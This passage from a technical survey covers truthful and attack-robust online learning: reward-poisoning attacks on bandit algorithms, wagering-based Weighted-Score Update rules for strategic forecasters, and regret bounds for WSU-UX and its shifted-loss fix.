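Dong and colleagues also worked out how large a budget an arm needs. The last time the learner pulls a weaker arm, the arm's inflation and bonus together must cover its gap. Ignoring noise, an arm with n pulls must therefore have spent at least

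(Δ − bonus)·n.

In the restaurant example, the budget needed is at least 196 for 2,000 recommendations and at least 512 for 4,000. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so the budget needed per recommendation approaches the full gap of 0.2. In general, an arm needs a budget of more than order k to get more than order k pulls, provided k is at least of order ln T. Dong and colleagues conjecture that no rule can have regret that grows more slowly than B_max.

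Their experiments compared the new rule with the standard combinatorial version of upper confidence bound. On synthetic data with 10 or 20 arms, 5,000 rounds and budgets of up to 130, the new rule had 8% to 31% less regret when choosing two arms a round. The results were closer on film recommendations, where the new rule usually earned slightly more but the standard rule did better in two of the nine settings.

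Thompson sampling's ranking also changed. In a test with 284 workers who labelled Amazon reviews, the platform chose two at a time, with a maximum budget of 500. Thompson sampling earned about 19,900 on one of the two datasets, compared with about 31,700 for ordinary upper confidence bounds and 32,100 for the new rule. But it beat the ordinary rule in a test on spreading information through a small social network. Together with the earlier simulations, these results don't support a general ranking of the rules.

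### An outside attacker needs a much smaller budget

Two earlier papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the same rules. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulled and what reward it produced, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pull a particular inferior arm, the target, in nearly every round. Jun and colleagues proved that the attacker can do this to ε-greedy and upper confidence bound rules by changing the rewards by only order ln T in total.

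The attacker lowers the rewards of every arm except the target. Suppose it wants the site to recommend the weaker restaurant. Whenever the site recommends the stronger one, the attacker lowers the rating by an average of 0.4, so a restaurant worth 0.6 appears to be worth 0.2. The stronger restaurant now appears worse, so the site, like any good learner, recommends it only occasionally, about 342 times in 10,000 rounds. The attacker has to act only in those rounds, and the site recommends the weaker restaurant in all the others.

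| Rounds | Total change to ratings | Site's regret if the attacker lowers the stronger restaurant's ratings | Site's regret if the weaker restaurant raises its own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 137 | 1,932 | 236 |
| 1,000,000 | 294 | about 199,900 | 578 |

When an arm's rewards are inflated, the learner pulls it more often, and any unaltered rewards from those pulls bring its estimated value back down. Lowering an arm's rewards leads to fewer pulls, so the learner collects little evidence to correct its estimate. Jun and colleagues point out that an attacker who tried to promote a target arm by raising its rewards would have to do so in nearly every round, so the total inflation would be proportional to the number of rounds, T.

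The attack depends on bandit feedback. With full information, as in the work on corrupted expert advice, a learner keeps receiving uncorrupted evidence about an expert even after an attacker has damaged that expert's record.

Unlike the attacker in the restaurant example, the attacker in the theorem doesn't know the arms' true averages, so it tracks the observed ones. Each time the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. If the learner uses upper confidence bounds, the attacker can also choose an extra margin Δ₀, and the learner then pulls each of the other arms at most about 2 + 9σ² (ln T)/Δ₀² times.

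Over a long run, an attacker can subtract even less in total by using a large margin. After one big subtraction, the rule won't pull an arm again until its exploration bonus makes up the deficit, and that bonus grows only as √(ln t). An attacker who knows T in advance can use this to reduce the total subtracted to about order √(ln T). In one simulation with two arms, the learner under attack pulled the target in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 times without an attack. Under attack, ε-greedy pulled the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with six without one.

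*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) describes another attack on upper confidence bound rules and proves the first lower bound on how much such attacks must change the rewards in total. The total change its attack makes matches this bound up to factors of order ln ln T. The paper suggests that upper confidence bound rules may be the easiest of the common rules to exploit, because randomised rules such as ε-greedy keep trying other arms at random.

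Randomisation doesn't remove the problem. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) proposed an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. They report that it causes regret proportional to T while changing the rewards by a total of order ln T. Jun and colleagues give a simpler argument for why such a general attack is possible. An attacker who knows the gaps between the arms' mean rewards can make the target arm look best, and any learner with regret of order ln T will then pull the other arms only about ln T times. A learner could avoid this by returning to apparently bad arms much more often, but it would then perform worse when nobody was cheating.

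Liu and Shroff also considered a learner that updates in batches, such as a news site that collects clicks all day and retrains its recommendation rule at night. An attacker who can edit the day's data finds the smallest set of changes that makes the learner rank the target arm first. For ε-greedy and upper confidence bounds, this is a standard optimisation problem because the observed averages depend linearly on the edits. The problem is harder for Thompson sampling, but they found an attack on it too.

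The three rules are therefore robust to arms that can change only their own rewards, but not to anyone who can lower the best arm's rewards. In practice, an arm can easily be in a position to lower a competitor's rewards too. A restaurant that gives away desserts fits the model of Feng and colleagues, but it becomes an outside attacker if it posts false bad reviews of a competitor.

### Rules designed for corrupted rewards

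In 2018 Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme proposed a randomised bandit rule that tolerates corruption even of the best arm's rewards. The adversary must choose how to corrupt every arm's reward before the learner picks an arm. The corruption level C is measured as for corrupted expert advice, so it includes changes to the rewards of arms the learner doesn't pull.

This way of counting explains much of the apparent conflict with the attacks above. If an adversary commits in advance to taking 0.4 off the stronger restaurant's rating in every round, the corruption level reaches 4,000 after 10,000 rounds, although the learner may see only a small part of that corruption. The attacker of Jun and colleagues acts after the learner chooses, and only the changes the learner sees count towards the total. Having to commit before the learner chooses doesn't limit an adversary who faces an upper confidence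 bound rule, because the adversary can compute the next choice and lower the stronger restaurant's rating only when the site is about to recommend it. The learner therefore benefits from this restriction only if it randomises.

The regret of the 2018 rule grows in proportion to C, with further factors for the number of arms and the logarithm of T. Gupta, Koren and Talwar improved on this in 2019, with a bound of order

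KC + Σ (ln T)/Δ_i · ln((K/δ) ln T),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten arms, the first term is ten times the corruption level. The bound of Feng and colleagues for the ordinary rules has no such factor of K in front of the total budget, but applies only if nobody can lower the best arm's rewards. They leave open whether rules designed for corruption could match or beat the ordinary ones when arms can only inflate their own rewards.

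## 2020–2023: truthful updates built from wagering rules

A forecaster can misstate a probability without spending anything, so a site that wants honest forecasts needs an update rule that rewards them. Freeman and colleagues showed how the linear update fails to reward honesty when forecasters want a large share of the total weight, and they built a rule that does reward it.

### How normalising the weights rewards a false report

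Three forecasters each start with a weight of 1 on a site that uses multiplicative weights with quadratic loss and η = 0.5. Forecaster 1 believes there is a 50% chance of rain, and the other two report 0%. If forecaster 1 reports 50%, its weight falls to 0.875 whether or not it rains. The others keep their full weight if the day is dry and lose half of it if it rains. Forecaster 1's share of the total weight is then 0.875/1.875, or 46.7%, if it rains and 0.875/2.875, or 30.4%, if it doesn't. Given its belief, its expected share is 38.55%.

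A report of 53% lowers forecaster 1's expected weight from 0.875 to 0.87455, as it should under a proper loss. But its expected share rises to 38.57%, because the weight it gains if it rains affects its share more than the weight it loses if it stays dry. Its expected share is highest when it reports about 53.3%.

An expert's share is w/(w + R), where w is its own weight and R is the combined weight of its rivals. For a given w, a little extra weight raises the share most when R equals w. In the example, w is close to 1, and R is 1 after rain and 2 after a dry day, so extra weight raises the share more after rain. Whether the best lie is too high or too low depends on the expert's weight relative to its rivals'. If forecaster 1 had only one rival, R would be 0.5 after rain and 1 after a dry day, and its best report would be about 48.6%.

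These gains are tiny, and they shrink as the learning rate falls. At η = 0.01, the best report in the three-forecaster example is 50.08%. Other rules leave more room for manipulation. Freeman and colleagues also examined gradient descent, which shifts weight in the direction that would have reduced the quadratic loss of the site's published average. Suppose a forecaster with a tenth of the weight believes the chance of rain is 60%, while everyone else reports 0%. With η = 0.1, it expects a share of 15.2% if it reports honestly and 17.5% if it reports 100%. Exaggerating helps because the forecaster believes the published average is far too low, and the rule gives most weight to whoever would raise that average the most.

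### Betting on forecasts

Freeman and colleagues found a remedy in work on wagering mechanisms, which are rules for bets among people who disagree about an event. Each participant reports a probability and stakes some money, and once the outcome is known, the mechanism divides the money among them. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed weighted-score wagering, which pays each participant

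stake × (1 − own loss + average loss),

where the average weights each participant's loss by their stake. The table shows the payouts after rain under quadratic loss, when the average loss is 0.151.

| Forecaster | Stake | Report | Loss | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50 | 90% | 0.01 | £57.05 |
| B | £30 | 60% | 0.16 | £29.73 |
| C | £20 | 30% | 0.49 | £13.22 |

A participant profits if their loss is below the average. The payouts always add up to the stakes, so the organiser needs no subsidy. Nobody can lose more than they staked. Lambert and colleagues listed desirable properties for such mechanisms and proved that only weighted-score wagering and a one-parameter generalisation of it have them all.

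A participant's report affects their payout through their own loss and through the average loss, which includes their own. If a participant has a fraction s of the total stakes, the two effects combine to −(1 − s) × stake × own loss. The rest of the payout depends on the other participants' losses, which the participant can't change. A participant therefore maximises their expected payout by minimising their own expected loss, and under a proper loss that means reporting what they believe.

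The mechanism has a known flaw, which Chen, Devanur and colleagues described in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*: a participant can make a guaranteed profit when others disagree. Suppose three people stake £10 each, and two of them report 20% and 80%. Their average loss is 0.34 whatever the weather. The third can report 50%, which always has a loss of 0.25, and make 60p knowing nothing about the weather. As Chen and colleagues put it, rewards do not necessarily go to the most informed participants. This doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, since someone who believes 70% expects a loss of only 0.21 from reporting that. But a participant who dislikes risk might prefer the certain profit.

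### From stakes to weights

Freeman and colleagues turn a wagering mechanism into an update rule by treating each expert's current share of the weight as its stake and its payout as its share for the next round. Because the payouts add up to the stakes, the new shares add up to 1 without normalisation. No share can become negative, because nobody can lose more than their stake. An expert who wants a larger share has the same incentives as a gambler who wants a larger payout, so if the mechanism encourages truthful reports, the update rule does too.

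Mortazavi and colleagues point out that, conversely, any truthful rule that directly updates the selection probabilities amounts to a truthful wagering mechanism with payouts that are never negative and always add up to the stakes. Chen and colleagues suggest dealing with guaranteed profits by having the organiser keep the money, but a learner can't do this because the selection probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

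Weighted-score wagering makes a poor learning rule when used directly, because an expert stakes everything it has each round. Suppose an expert with share s has a loss of 1 while every other expert has a loss of 0. The average loss is then s, so the expert's new share is s × (1 − 1 + s), or s². An expert that starts with 10% would have 1% after one such round, 0.01% after two, and a share of 10⁻³² after five. Because no share can more than double in a round, the expert would then need at least 103 rounds to return to 10%, however good its forecasts were.

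The solution is to let experts stake only a fraction η of their share, with η at most one half. An expert with share π and loss ℓ then has a next share of

η·π(1 − ℓ + L) + (1 − η)·π = π(1 − η(ℓ − L)),

where L is the average loss, weighted by the current shares. Freeman and colleagues call this rule Weighted-Score Update. It resembles the linear update in multiplicative weights, except that it uses the expert's loss relative to the average. A similar formula already existed in an algorithm called D-Prod, which compares each expert with a fixed mixture of experts instead of the current one.

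The table applies both rules to forecaster 1, who believes the chance of rain is 50% and has two rivals who report 0%.

| Report of forecaster 1 | Multiplicative weights: share after rain | After a dry day | Expected | Weighted-Score Update: share after rain | After a dry day | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45.05% | 31.51% | 38.28% | 40.44% | 31.56% | 36.00% |
| 50% | 46.67% | 30.43% | 38.55% | 41.67% | 30.56% | 36.11% |
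| 53% | 47.08% | 30.06% | 38.57% | 41.99% | 30.21% | 36.10% |
| 60% | 47.92% | 29.08% | 38.50% | 42.67% | 29.33% | 36.00% |

Under Weighted-Score Update, forecaster 1's expected share when it reports p is 0.3611 − (p − 0.5)²/9, which is highest when it reports its true belief of 0.5.

### Why linearity is enough

Weighted-Score Update is truthful because an expert's next share is a linear function of its own loss. Since L includes that loss with weight π, the coefficient of ℓ is −ηπ(1 − π), regardless of the outcome. The remaining terms depend on the rivals' losses, which the expert's report does not affect. The expert's expected share is therefore a constant minus a fixed multiple of its expected loss. Under a proper loss, honest reporting minimizes that expected loss and so maximizes the expected share.

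Multiplicative weights lacks this property. After normalisation, its update is the formula above with η/(1 − ηL) in place of η. If forecaster 1 is honest, L is 0.75 after rain and 0.083 after a dry day, so the effective learning rate is 0.8 and 0.52 respectively. Forecaster 1 can gain by lying because this rate depends on the weather and on its own report.

*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) treats linearity as a general way to make updates truthful, noting that typical mirror descent and follow the regularized leader algorithms are not. Linearity in the learner's own loss is sufficient for truthfulness but not necessary. Any update is truthful if, with the other reports held fixed, the expert's next share is a proper scoring rule for its report. But using the learner's own loss also makes the regret easy to bound.

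### The regret bound

The proof is shorter than the classical one for multiplicative weights, because the weights are already probabilities. The best expert starts with a share of 1/K, and after T rounds its share cannot exceed 1. If d is its loss minus the average loss in a given round, then

1 ≥ (1/K) × the product of (1 − ηd) over all rounds.

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x² gives

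0 ≥ −ln K − η·Σd − η²·Σd².

The sum of d over all rounds is the best expert's total loss minus the learner's, which is the negative of the regret. Each d² is at most 1, so the regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT. Setting η = √(ln K / T) makes this 2√(T ln K), the same bound as for multiplicative weights. Since the experts have no reason to lie, the bound also covers belief regret.

If the site doesn't know how long it will run, it can guess a number of days, restart with equal shares when they run out, and double the guess each time. This multiplies the bound by about 3.4. Experts still have no reason to lie. On the last day before a restart, their reports don't affect the next day's shares, so lying gains them nothing.

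The site can also publish the weighted average of the reports instead of following one expert at random. The experts' incentives stay the same because their weights are updated in the same way. The regret bound still holds if the loss is convex, as quadratic loss is, because the loss of the weighted average report is then at most the weighted average of the experts' losses.

Sadeghi and Fazel later proved a bound of order √(Λ ln K) + ln K for the same rule, where Λ is the learner's own total loss. If the site loses 0.2 a day, Λ is a fifth of T, and the main term is less than half its worst-case value.

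### Why this does not contradict the 2017 result

The negative result of Roughgarden and Schrijvers concerns sites judged by absolute loss, whereas Freeman and colleagues consider only proper losses.

Weighted-Score Update doesn't solve the problem of absolute loss. Suppose one forecaster is certain every day and right on 60% of days, while another always reports 50%. The first has the lower absolute loss (0.4 a day against 0.5), but the second has the lower quadratic loss (0.25 against 0.4). A site that runs Weighted-Score Update on quadratic loss will move nearly all its weight to the second forecaster, so its absolute loss will stay about 0.1 a day higher than the first forecaster's. If the site uses absolute loss in the update instead, forecasters again round their beliefs to 0 or 1.

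### A test on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested their rule on data from a FiveThirtyEight contest in which members of the public gave probabilities for the winners of American football games. Each season had 267 games. In 2018–19, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast every game, and in 2019–20, 375 of 15,140 did. For each group size, the researchers drew ten groups at random from these forecasters and ran each algorithm 50 times on each group, using quadratic loss.

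Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as multiplicative weights in both seasons, whether the learner followed one forecaster at random or used the weighted average. Hedge did better than both, in line with its lower regret bound under quadratic loss. Freeman and colleagues did not settle whether a truthful rule could match that bound, and Sadeghi and Fazel still listed the question as open in 2023.

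Every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts, so the test measures how much regret a site adds by switching to a truthful rule when the reports stay the same. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how much a site would lose if forecasters misreported under multiplicative weights. It is also unknown whether the recorded forecasts were honest. The contest had a public leaderboard, and someone who wants to finish first among 15,000 people may do best by reporting extreme forecasts.

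The algebra also predicts the close match between the two rules. With five forecasters and 267 games, the theorem's learning rate is about 0.08. At that rate, on a game with an average loss of 0.25, multiplicative weights moves the shares only about 2% more strongly than Weighted-Score Update does. The regret bound is not very informative for a single season because it allows a regret of about 41, while answering 50% for every game would give a total loss of only 67.

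A longer simulation with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds produced the same match. The chance of the event was 40% in the first half and 60% in the second, and the experts' beliefs were random numbers from three ranges. Here the choice of update mattered much less than whether the learner averaged the reports. A simple average of all 50 beliefs is close to 50% and loses about 0.25 a round, while even the better groups of experts lose about 0.31 each. The learners that published averages therefore had negative regret, and Hedge had no advantage over the others.

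### Choosing several experts at once

Many contests reward more than one winner. In 2023, for example, a contest on the data science site Kaggle paid its top eight forecasters of college basketball. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, consider a learner that picks m of its K experts each round, where each expert wants to be among those picked next. They use quadratic loss and two measures of how well the learner did:

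- Modular utility is 1 minus the average loss of the chosen experts. An expert adds the same amount whoever else is on the list.
- Submodular utility is 1 minus the product of their losses. It is high if at least one chosen expert does well, so an expert adds less to a list that is already good.

Submodular utility suits a computer that can keep m files ready in fast storage and uses several programs to predict which file the user will want next, because only one prediction has to be correct. For example, an expert with a loss of 0.5 has a utility of 0.5 on its own, but if the learner has already picked an expert with a loss of 0.1, adding it raises the utility only from 0.9 to 0.95.

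The learner can treat every set of m experts as a single expert and run Weighted-Score Update on the sets. This is truthful when utility is modular, because an expert's chance of selection is the total share of the sets that include it, which is linear in the expert's own loss. But the learner has to update a weight for every set, and there are 15,504 ways to pick five experts from 20 and more than 75 million ways to pick five from 100. The regret bound, of order √(mT ln(K/m)), is also larger than that of other methods by a factor of √m.

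### Adding noise to the experts' records

For modular utility, Sadeghi and Fazel use an established method called follow the perturbed leader. Each round, the learner adds random noise to every expert's total past loss and picks the m experts with the lowest results. The learner needs to store only one number per expert.

This rule is only approximately truthful. An expert gets a place if its noise falls below some cut-off, which depends on its own record and on its rivals'. Rain and dry weather lead to different cut-offs, because the rivals' losses differ. The expert's best report satisfies

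odds of the best report = odds of the belief ÷ A,

where A is the probability density of the noise at the dry-weather cut-off divided by its density at the rainy one. If the two densities are equal, honesty is best.

The two densities are nearly equal if the noise has a suitable shape and a large enough scale. Sadeghi and Fazel recommend the Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. If its scale is σ, moving the cut-off by one unit of loss changes the density by a factor of at most exp(1/σ). The relevant shift is at most two units, so A lies between exp(−2/σ) and exp(2/σ). With Gaussian noise, this factor grows without limit in the tails, so an expert far behind the leaders could gain a lot by misreporting.

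Sadeghi and Fazel's regret bound is smallest when the scale σ is √(T/ln(K/m)), or about 85 for 10,000 rounds with five picks from 20 experts. They prove that an expert's best report is then within 2/(σ − 2) of the expert's belief, or 2.4 percentage points. The limits on A imply an even smaller distortion. They allow the odds to change by at most 2.4%, so an expert whose belief is 50% would report at most 50.6%.

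The largest useful lie shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so even if experts lie in every round, their lies change total losses over T rounds by at most order √T. The regret measured against true beliefs is therefore still of order √(T ln(K/m)).

### Filling the places one by one

For submodular utility, Sadeghi and Fazel build on an earlier algorithm called online greedy, which runs m copies of a single-expert rule, here Weighted-Score Update. Each copy fills one place on the list. If a copy draws an expert who already has a place, it draws again. The learner judges each copy by how much its expert added to the utility of the experts picked before it.

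Finding the best set is computationally hard even with full knowledge of the losses, so the guarantee compares the learner with a fraction of the best fixed set's utility. Online greedy achieves a fraction of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Sadeghi and Fazel's online distorted greedy changes how the learner credits each copy and raises this to 1 − c/e, where the curvature c is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly returns diminish. For modular utility, c is 0, so the learner is compared with the full value of the best set.

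The improvement is negligible for the paper's product utility with many experts. The curvature c compares what an expert adds on its own with what it adds when all the others are already on the list. If 20 experts each have a loss of 0.25, the last one adds almost nothing, so c differs from 1 by less than one part in a hundred billion.

| Algorithm | Utility | Truthfulness, according to Sadeghi and Fazel | Benchmark | Order of regret |
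|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-Score Update on all sets | Modular | Exact | Best set | √(mT ln(K/m)) |
| Follow the perturbed leader, Laplace noise | Modular | Approximate | Best set | √(T ln(K/m)) |
| Online distorted greedy | Modular | Exact | Best set | √(mT ln K) + m ln K |
| Online distorted greedy | Submodular | Not claimed | 1 − c/e of the best set | √(mT ln K) + m ln K |
| Online greedy | Submodular | Exact | 1 − 1/e of the best set | √(mT ln K) + m ln K |

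The first version of the paper described online distorted greedy as truthful for submodular utility too. The published version limits this claim to modular utility and recommends plain online greedy for the submodular case.

The argument for online greedy has a gap. In the copy that fills the second place, the learner multiplies an expert's loss by the loss of whoever took the first place. This factor depends on the weather, so it distorts incentives much as normalisation does, although Sadeghi and Fazel reason that it doesn't affect them because the expert can't control it. Suppose the forecaster in first place reported a 10% chance of rain. The factor is then 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't, so only rainy days matter much for the second place. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% would maximise its expected share in that copy by reporting about 99%. Its report also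 affects its share in the first copy, where an honest report is best. If its shares in the two copies are equal, the best compromise is about 64%, ignoring repeated draws.

Repeated draws also prevent exact truthfulness in the modular case, though the effect is small. An expert's chance of getting the second place depends on its share divided by the total share of all experts still available, and this ratio is no longer linear in the expert's loss. If the learner picks two of the three forecasters from the earlier example, with η = 0.5, Forecaster 1's best report is about 46.5% instead of 50%, which raises its chance of selection from 68.24% to 68.25%. Running Weighted-Score Update on all the sets avoids the problem because it draws the whole list at once.

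Sadeghi and Fazel tested the two modular algorithms on FiveThirtyEight's football contest for 2022–23, which had 284 games and 274 complete records. The learner picked five forecasters from groups of 20 or 100. The average regret of both algorithms fell towards zero over the season, and both did better than FiveThirtyEight's combined forecast.

To imitate dishonest reports under follow the perturbed leader, the researchers added random errors to the recorded forecasts, up to the limit of 2/(σ − 2). With so few games, this limit is about 16 percentage points for groups of 20 and 26 points for groups of 100. Under the tighter limit on the odds, a self-interested forecaster can shift its report by only about 3.5 points in the smaller groups and 5 points in the larger ones. The errors in the test could therefore be much larger than any useful lie. However, they were random, whereas forecasters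 who lie for influence may all shift their reports in the same direction.

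## 2020–2024: truthful updates when only one expert is heard

Weighted-Score Update compares each expert's loss with the average loss of all the experts, so it needs a report from every expert in every round. That isn't always possible. Mortazavi and colleagues give the example of an agency that pays one forecaster, say $1,000, to research an event. The other forecasters receive nothing, do no research and never form a belief about the event. Each forecaster still wants the agency to hire it next time, but the agency now learns only one loss per round.

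### Why the existing rules fail

EXP3 divides the chosen expert's loss by its selection probability, which magnifies the incentive problem in Hedge. Suppose a forecaster has a 2% share of the weight and the learning rate is 0.01. Dividing by 0.02 multiplies the forecaster's loss by 50, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate to 0.5. As in the earlier Hedge example, a forecaster who believes there is an 80% chance of rain then does best by reporting about 85%. Forecasters that the site consults more often have less reason to exaggerate.

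The obvious alternative is to put the same estimates into Weighted-Score Update. If the site picks an expert with share π and sees loss ℓ, the expert's next share is then

π − η(1 − π)ℓ.

The update is linear in ℓ, so experts do best by reporting honestly under a proper loss. But the amount subtracted hardly depends on the expert's share. With η = 0.01, an expert with a share of 0.5% who suffers a loss of 1 would end up with a share of about −0.5%, which is not a valid probability. This happens because a linear factor becomes negative when the estimated loss is large enough. EXP3 avoids the problem by using an exponential factor, which is always positive.

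Freeman and colleagues solved this by making sure that no selection probability gets too small. Their rule, WSU-UX (Weighted-Score Update with Uniform Exploration), keeps a share π for each expert but draws the day's expert with probability

π̃ = (1 − γ)π + γ/K.

In effect, the site ignores the shares on a fraction γ of days and picks one of the K experts uniformly at random. It then estimates losses as EXP3 does, dividing the observed loss by π̃, and applies Weighted-Score Update to the estimates. No estimate can exceed K/γ, so the shares stay valid if γ is at least 2ηK, which is 0.2 with ten experts and η = 0.01. At γ = 0.2, the site picks the expert in the example with probability 2.4% instead of 0.5%, and a loss of 1 reduces that expert's share to about 0.3%.

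No report can change the uniform draws, so they don't affect incentives. The rest of an expert's selection probability is still linear in its own loss, so WSU-UX is truthful for myopic experts.

### Where the exponent of two thirds comes from

Freeman and colleagues proved that the regret of WSU-UX is at most

γT + ηKT/γ + (ln K)/η + 2ηKT.

The first term is the extra loss from random exploration. The term (ln K)/η reflects how long the site takes to move its weight to the best expert. The term 2ηKT is the usual extra loss from noisy estimates, and it also appears in the analysis of EXP3.

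The term ηKT/γ does the most to weaken the regret bound. As with full information, the proof follows the best expert's share and uses ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x², which introduces the square of that expert's estimated loss. The estimate is ℓ/π̃ with probability π̃ and zero otherwise, so its square averages ℓ²/π̃. If the best expert has done badly so far, its π̃ may be as small as γ/K, and the average square can then reach K/γ. The proof for EXP3 avoids this by working with the sum of all the weights, where each expert's squared estimate is multiplied by that expert's share and the small probabilities cancel.

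A site therefore can't make γ very small, as it could if exploration only had to keep the shares positive. Setting γ = √(ηK) makes the regret from exploration equal to the term that grows as γ shrinks. The best η is then of order T^(−2/3), which gives a regret bound of 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). With ten experts and a million rounds, this is about 143,000, compared with roughly 9,600 for EXP3 with honest experts. Making the run a thousand times longer multiplies the WSU-UX bound by 100 and the EXP3 bound by about 32.

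If the best expert never has any loss, its estimated loss is always zero, so the extra term in the regret bound disappears and WSU-UX matches EXP3's order of regret. Freeman and colleagues didn't know whether WSU-UX actually incurs this extra regret in other cases or whether their proof was too weak to rule it out.

### One season of football forecasts

They ran WSU-UX and EXP3 on the FiveThirtyEight football forecasts they had used for the full-information rules, now letting the learner see only one forecaster per game. The regret of WSU-UX was only slightly higher than that of EXP3 and, in their view, appeared much lower than expected from the T^(2/3) bound. This gave some reason to suspect that the bound they had proved was loose. Results were similar for the 2018–19 and 2019–20 seasons.

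However, 267 games are too few to distinguish the two rates. With five forecasters, the WSU-UX bound is about 419, which is more than a learner could lose by being completely wrong about every game. At the theorem's settings, the learning rate is about 0.008 and the site picks at random in about a fifth of the games. If a forecaster's loss were 0.05 below average in every game, its share would grow only from 20% to about 22% over the season, so the season barely tests how well the rule learns.

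### A loss sequence that no tuning escapes

Mortazavi and colleagues showed in 2024 that WSU-UX does incur the extra regret. For any η and γ that meet the algorithm's conditions, and for any sufficiently long run, they found a sequence of losses for just two experts on which its regret is at least of order T^(2/3).

Some settings fail on very simple sequences, such as one in which one expert always has a loss of 0 and the other always has a loss of 1.

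- If γ is above T^(−1/3), random exploration alone makes the site pick the bad expert on at least γT/2 days, which is more than T^(2/3)/2.
- If η is below T^(−2/3), the site learns too slowly. The bad expert's share starts at one half and falls by at most η/4 a day on average, so its average share is still at least a quarter after 1/η days. By then the site has lost at least T^(2/3)/4.

For the remaining settings, Mortazavi and colleagues used a sequence with two phases.

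| Phase | Length | Loss of expert 1 | Loss of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 1% of rounds | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The other 99% | 0 | 1 |

Expert 1 is far better overall but starts badly. By the middle of phase 1, its share is negligible, and the site picks it almost only through random exploration. Each time this happens, the site divides the loss by a very small probability and cuts the expert's share sharply.

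Under a linear update, a few large cuts reduce an expert's share more than many small ones with the same total. Suppose a site sets γ = 4η, the lowest value WSU-UX allows with two experts. Once expert 1's share is negligible, the site picks that expert with probability 2η, and each pick halves the share. About two picks occur in every 1/η rounds, leaving a quarter of the share. Hedge, with every loss observed, would leave 1/e, or about 37%. In phase 2 the share grows by a factor of e every 1/η rounds, so the recovery takes about 1.39 times as long as the decline.

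The site loses almost every round until expert 1 recovers. Over a very long run with this setting, its regret therefore grows linearly, at about 0.39% of T. With EXP3's usual learning rate and 100 million rounds, the regret would be roughly 350,000, while EXP3's own bound is about 24,000. A larger γ makes the cuts smaller but requires more exploration.

Mortazavi and colleagues proved that the regret on this sequence is at least

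c₁/η + c₂ηKT/γ + c₃γT

for some positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. Apart from these constants, the product of the three terms is KT², whatever the values of η and γ. Three numbers with that product can't all be smaller than K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so improving one term always worsens another.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that expert 1 recovers. Its share must stay tiny long enough to make the estimates very noisy, but the site must eventually follow it, or the lower bound wouldn't include the loss from continued exploration. Mortazavi and colleagues showed that expert 1 very probably regains a share of at least a quarter within the first 20% of rounds after the switch, and then soon dominates.

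The theorem covers only WSU-UX with γ at least 2ηK. Shares can remain valid with γ as low as ηK, but Mortazavi and colleagues were unsure whether their analysis would work close to that limit. They also left open whether another truthful rule could achieve regret of order √T. They had some reason to doubt it, because truthfulness leaves little freedom in designing the update and WSU-UX was a natural choice.

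### Shifting the loss

Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *PRODuctive bandits*, found that a small change to WSU-UX removes the extra regret. An earlier version of the same paper is *Incentive-compatible Bandits*. Before dividing by the selection probability, the site multiplies the chosen expert's loss by

1 − η/π̃.

The idea comes from comparing the linear update with Hedge. If x is the learning rate times the estimated loss, Hedge multiplies the expert's weight by exp(−x), which is approximately 1 − x + x²/2 when x is small. The linear update keeps only 1 − x. This makes little difference with full information, where x is at most η. Under bandit feedback, x can be as large as η/π̃, and without the x²/2 term the linear update too heavily penalizes experts that the site rarely hears.

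Adding x²/2 to the update would make it quadratic in the loss, and experts would again have a reason to lie. The factor 1 − η/π̃ avoids this because it depends only on η and the selection probability π̃, which are both fixed before the expert reports. For example, if η = 0.01 and π̃ = 0.04, the site multiplies the loss by 0.75. A loss of 1 then has the following effect, ignoring what the expert gets back when the shares are rebalanced.

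| Update | Fraction of its share the expert keeps |
|---|---|
| Linear, as in WSU-UX | 0.750 |
| Exponential, as in EXP3 | 0.779 |
| Linear with the shifted loss | 0.813 |

The shift overcorrects, leaving the expert with more weight than it would have under the exponential update. Zimmert and Marinov accept this because a linear rule can't match the second-order term exactly, and the regret bound still holds with the extra weight.

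In the proof, the shift lowers the best expert's total estimated loss by η times the sum of its ℓ/π̃ on average. This fully cancels the problematic term in the old analysis, η times the sum of ℓ²/π̃, because losses lie between 0 and 1 and so ℓ² is never more than ℓ. The shift also lowers the site's own estimated loss, but by at most about 2ηK per round, because the site's average weights each expert by its share.

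The remainder is at most (ln K)/η + 4ηKT, plus γT for exploration. The site can now use γ = 2ηK, the smallest value that keeps the shares valid. (The paper's theorem sets γ = ηK/2, which is too small for the condition it relies on, but correcting this changes only the constant.) With the best choice of η, the regret is at most about 4.9√(KT ln K). For ten experts and a million rounds, this is about 23,500, a sixth of the earlier bound.

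With γ = 4η, the two-phase sequence is no longer a problem, because the site loses less overall than expert 1 does. Each pick of expert 1 during its bad phase now removes a quarter of expert 1's share instead of half, and the share recovers in about 0.58 times the time it took to decline.

### LB-Prod

Zimmert and Marinov also designed a rule, LB-Prod, that needs neither random exploration nor division by small probabilities. "LB" stands for "log barrier", a penalty that grows without limit as any share approaches zero, and "Prod" is the established name for linear updates.

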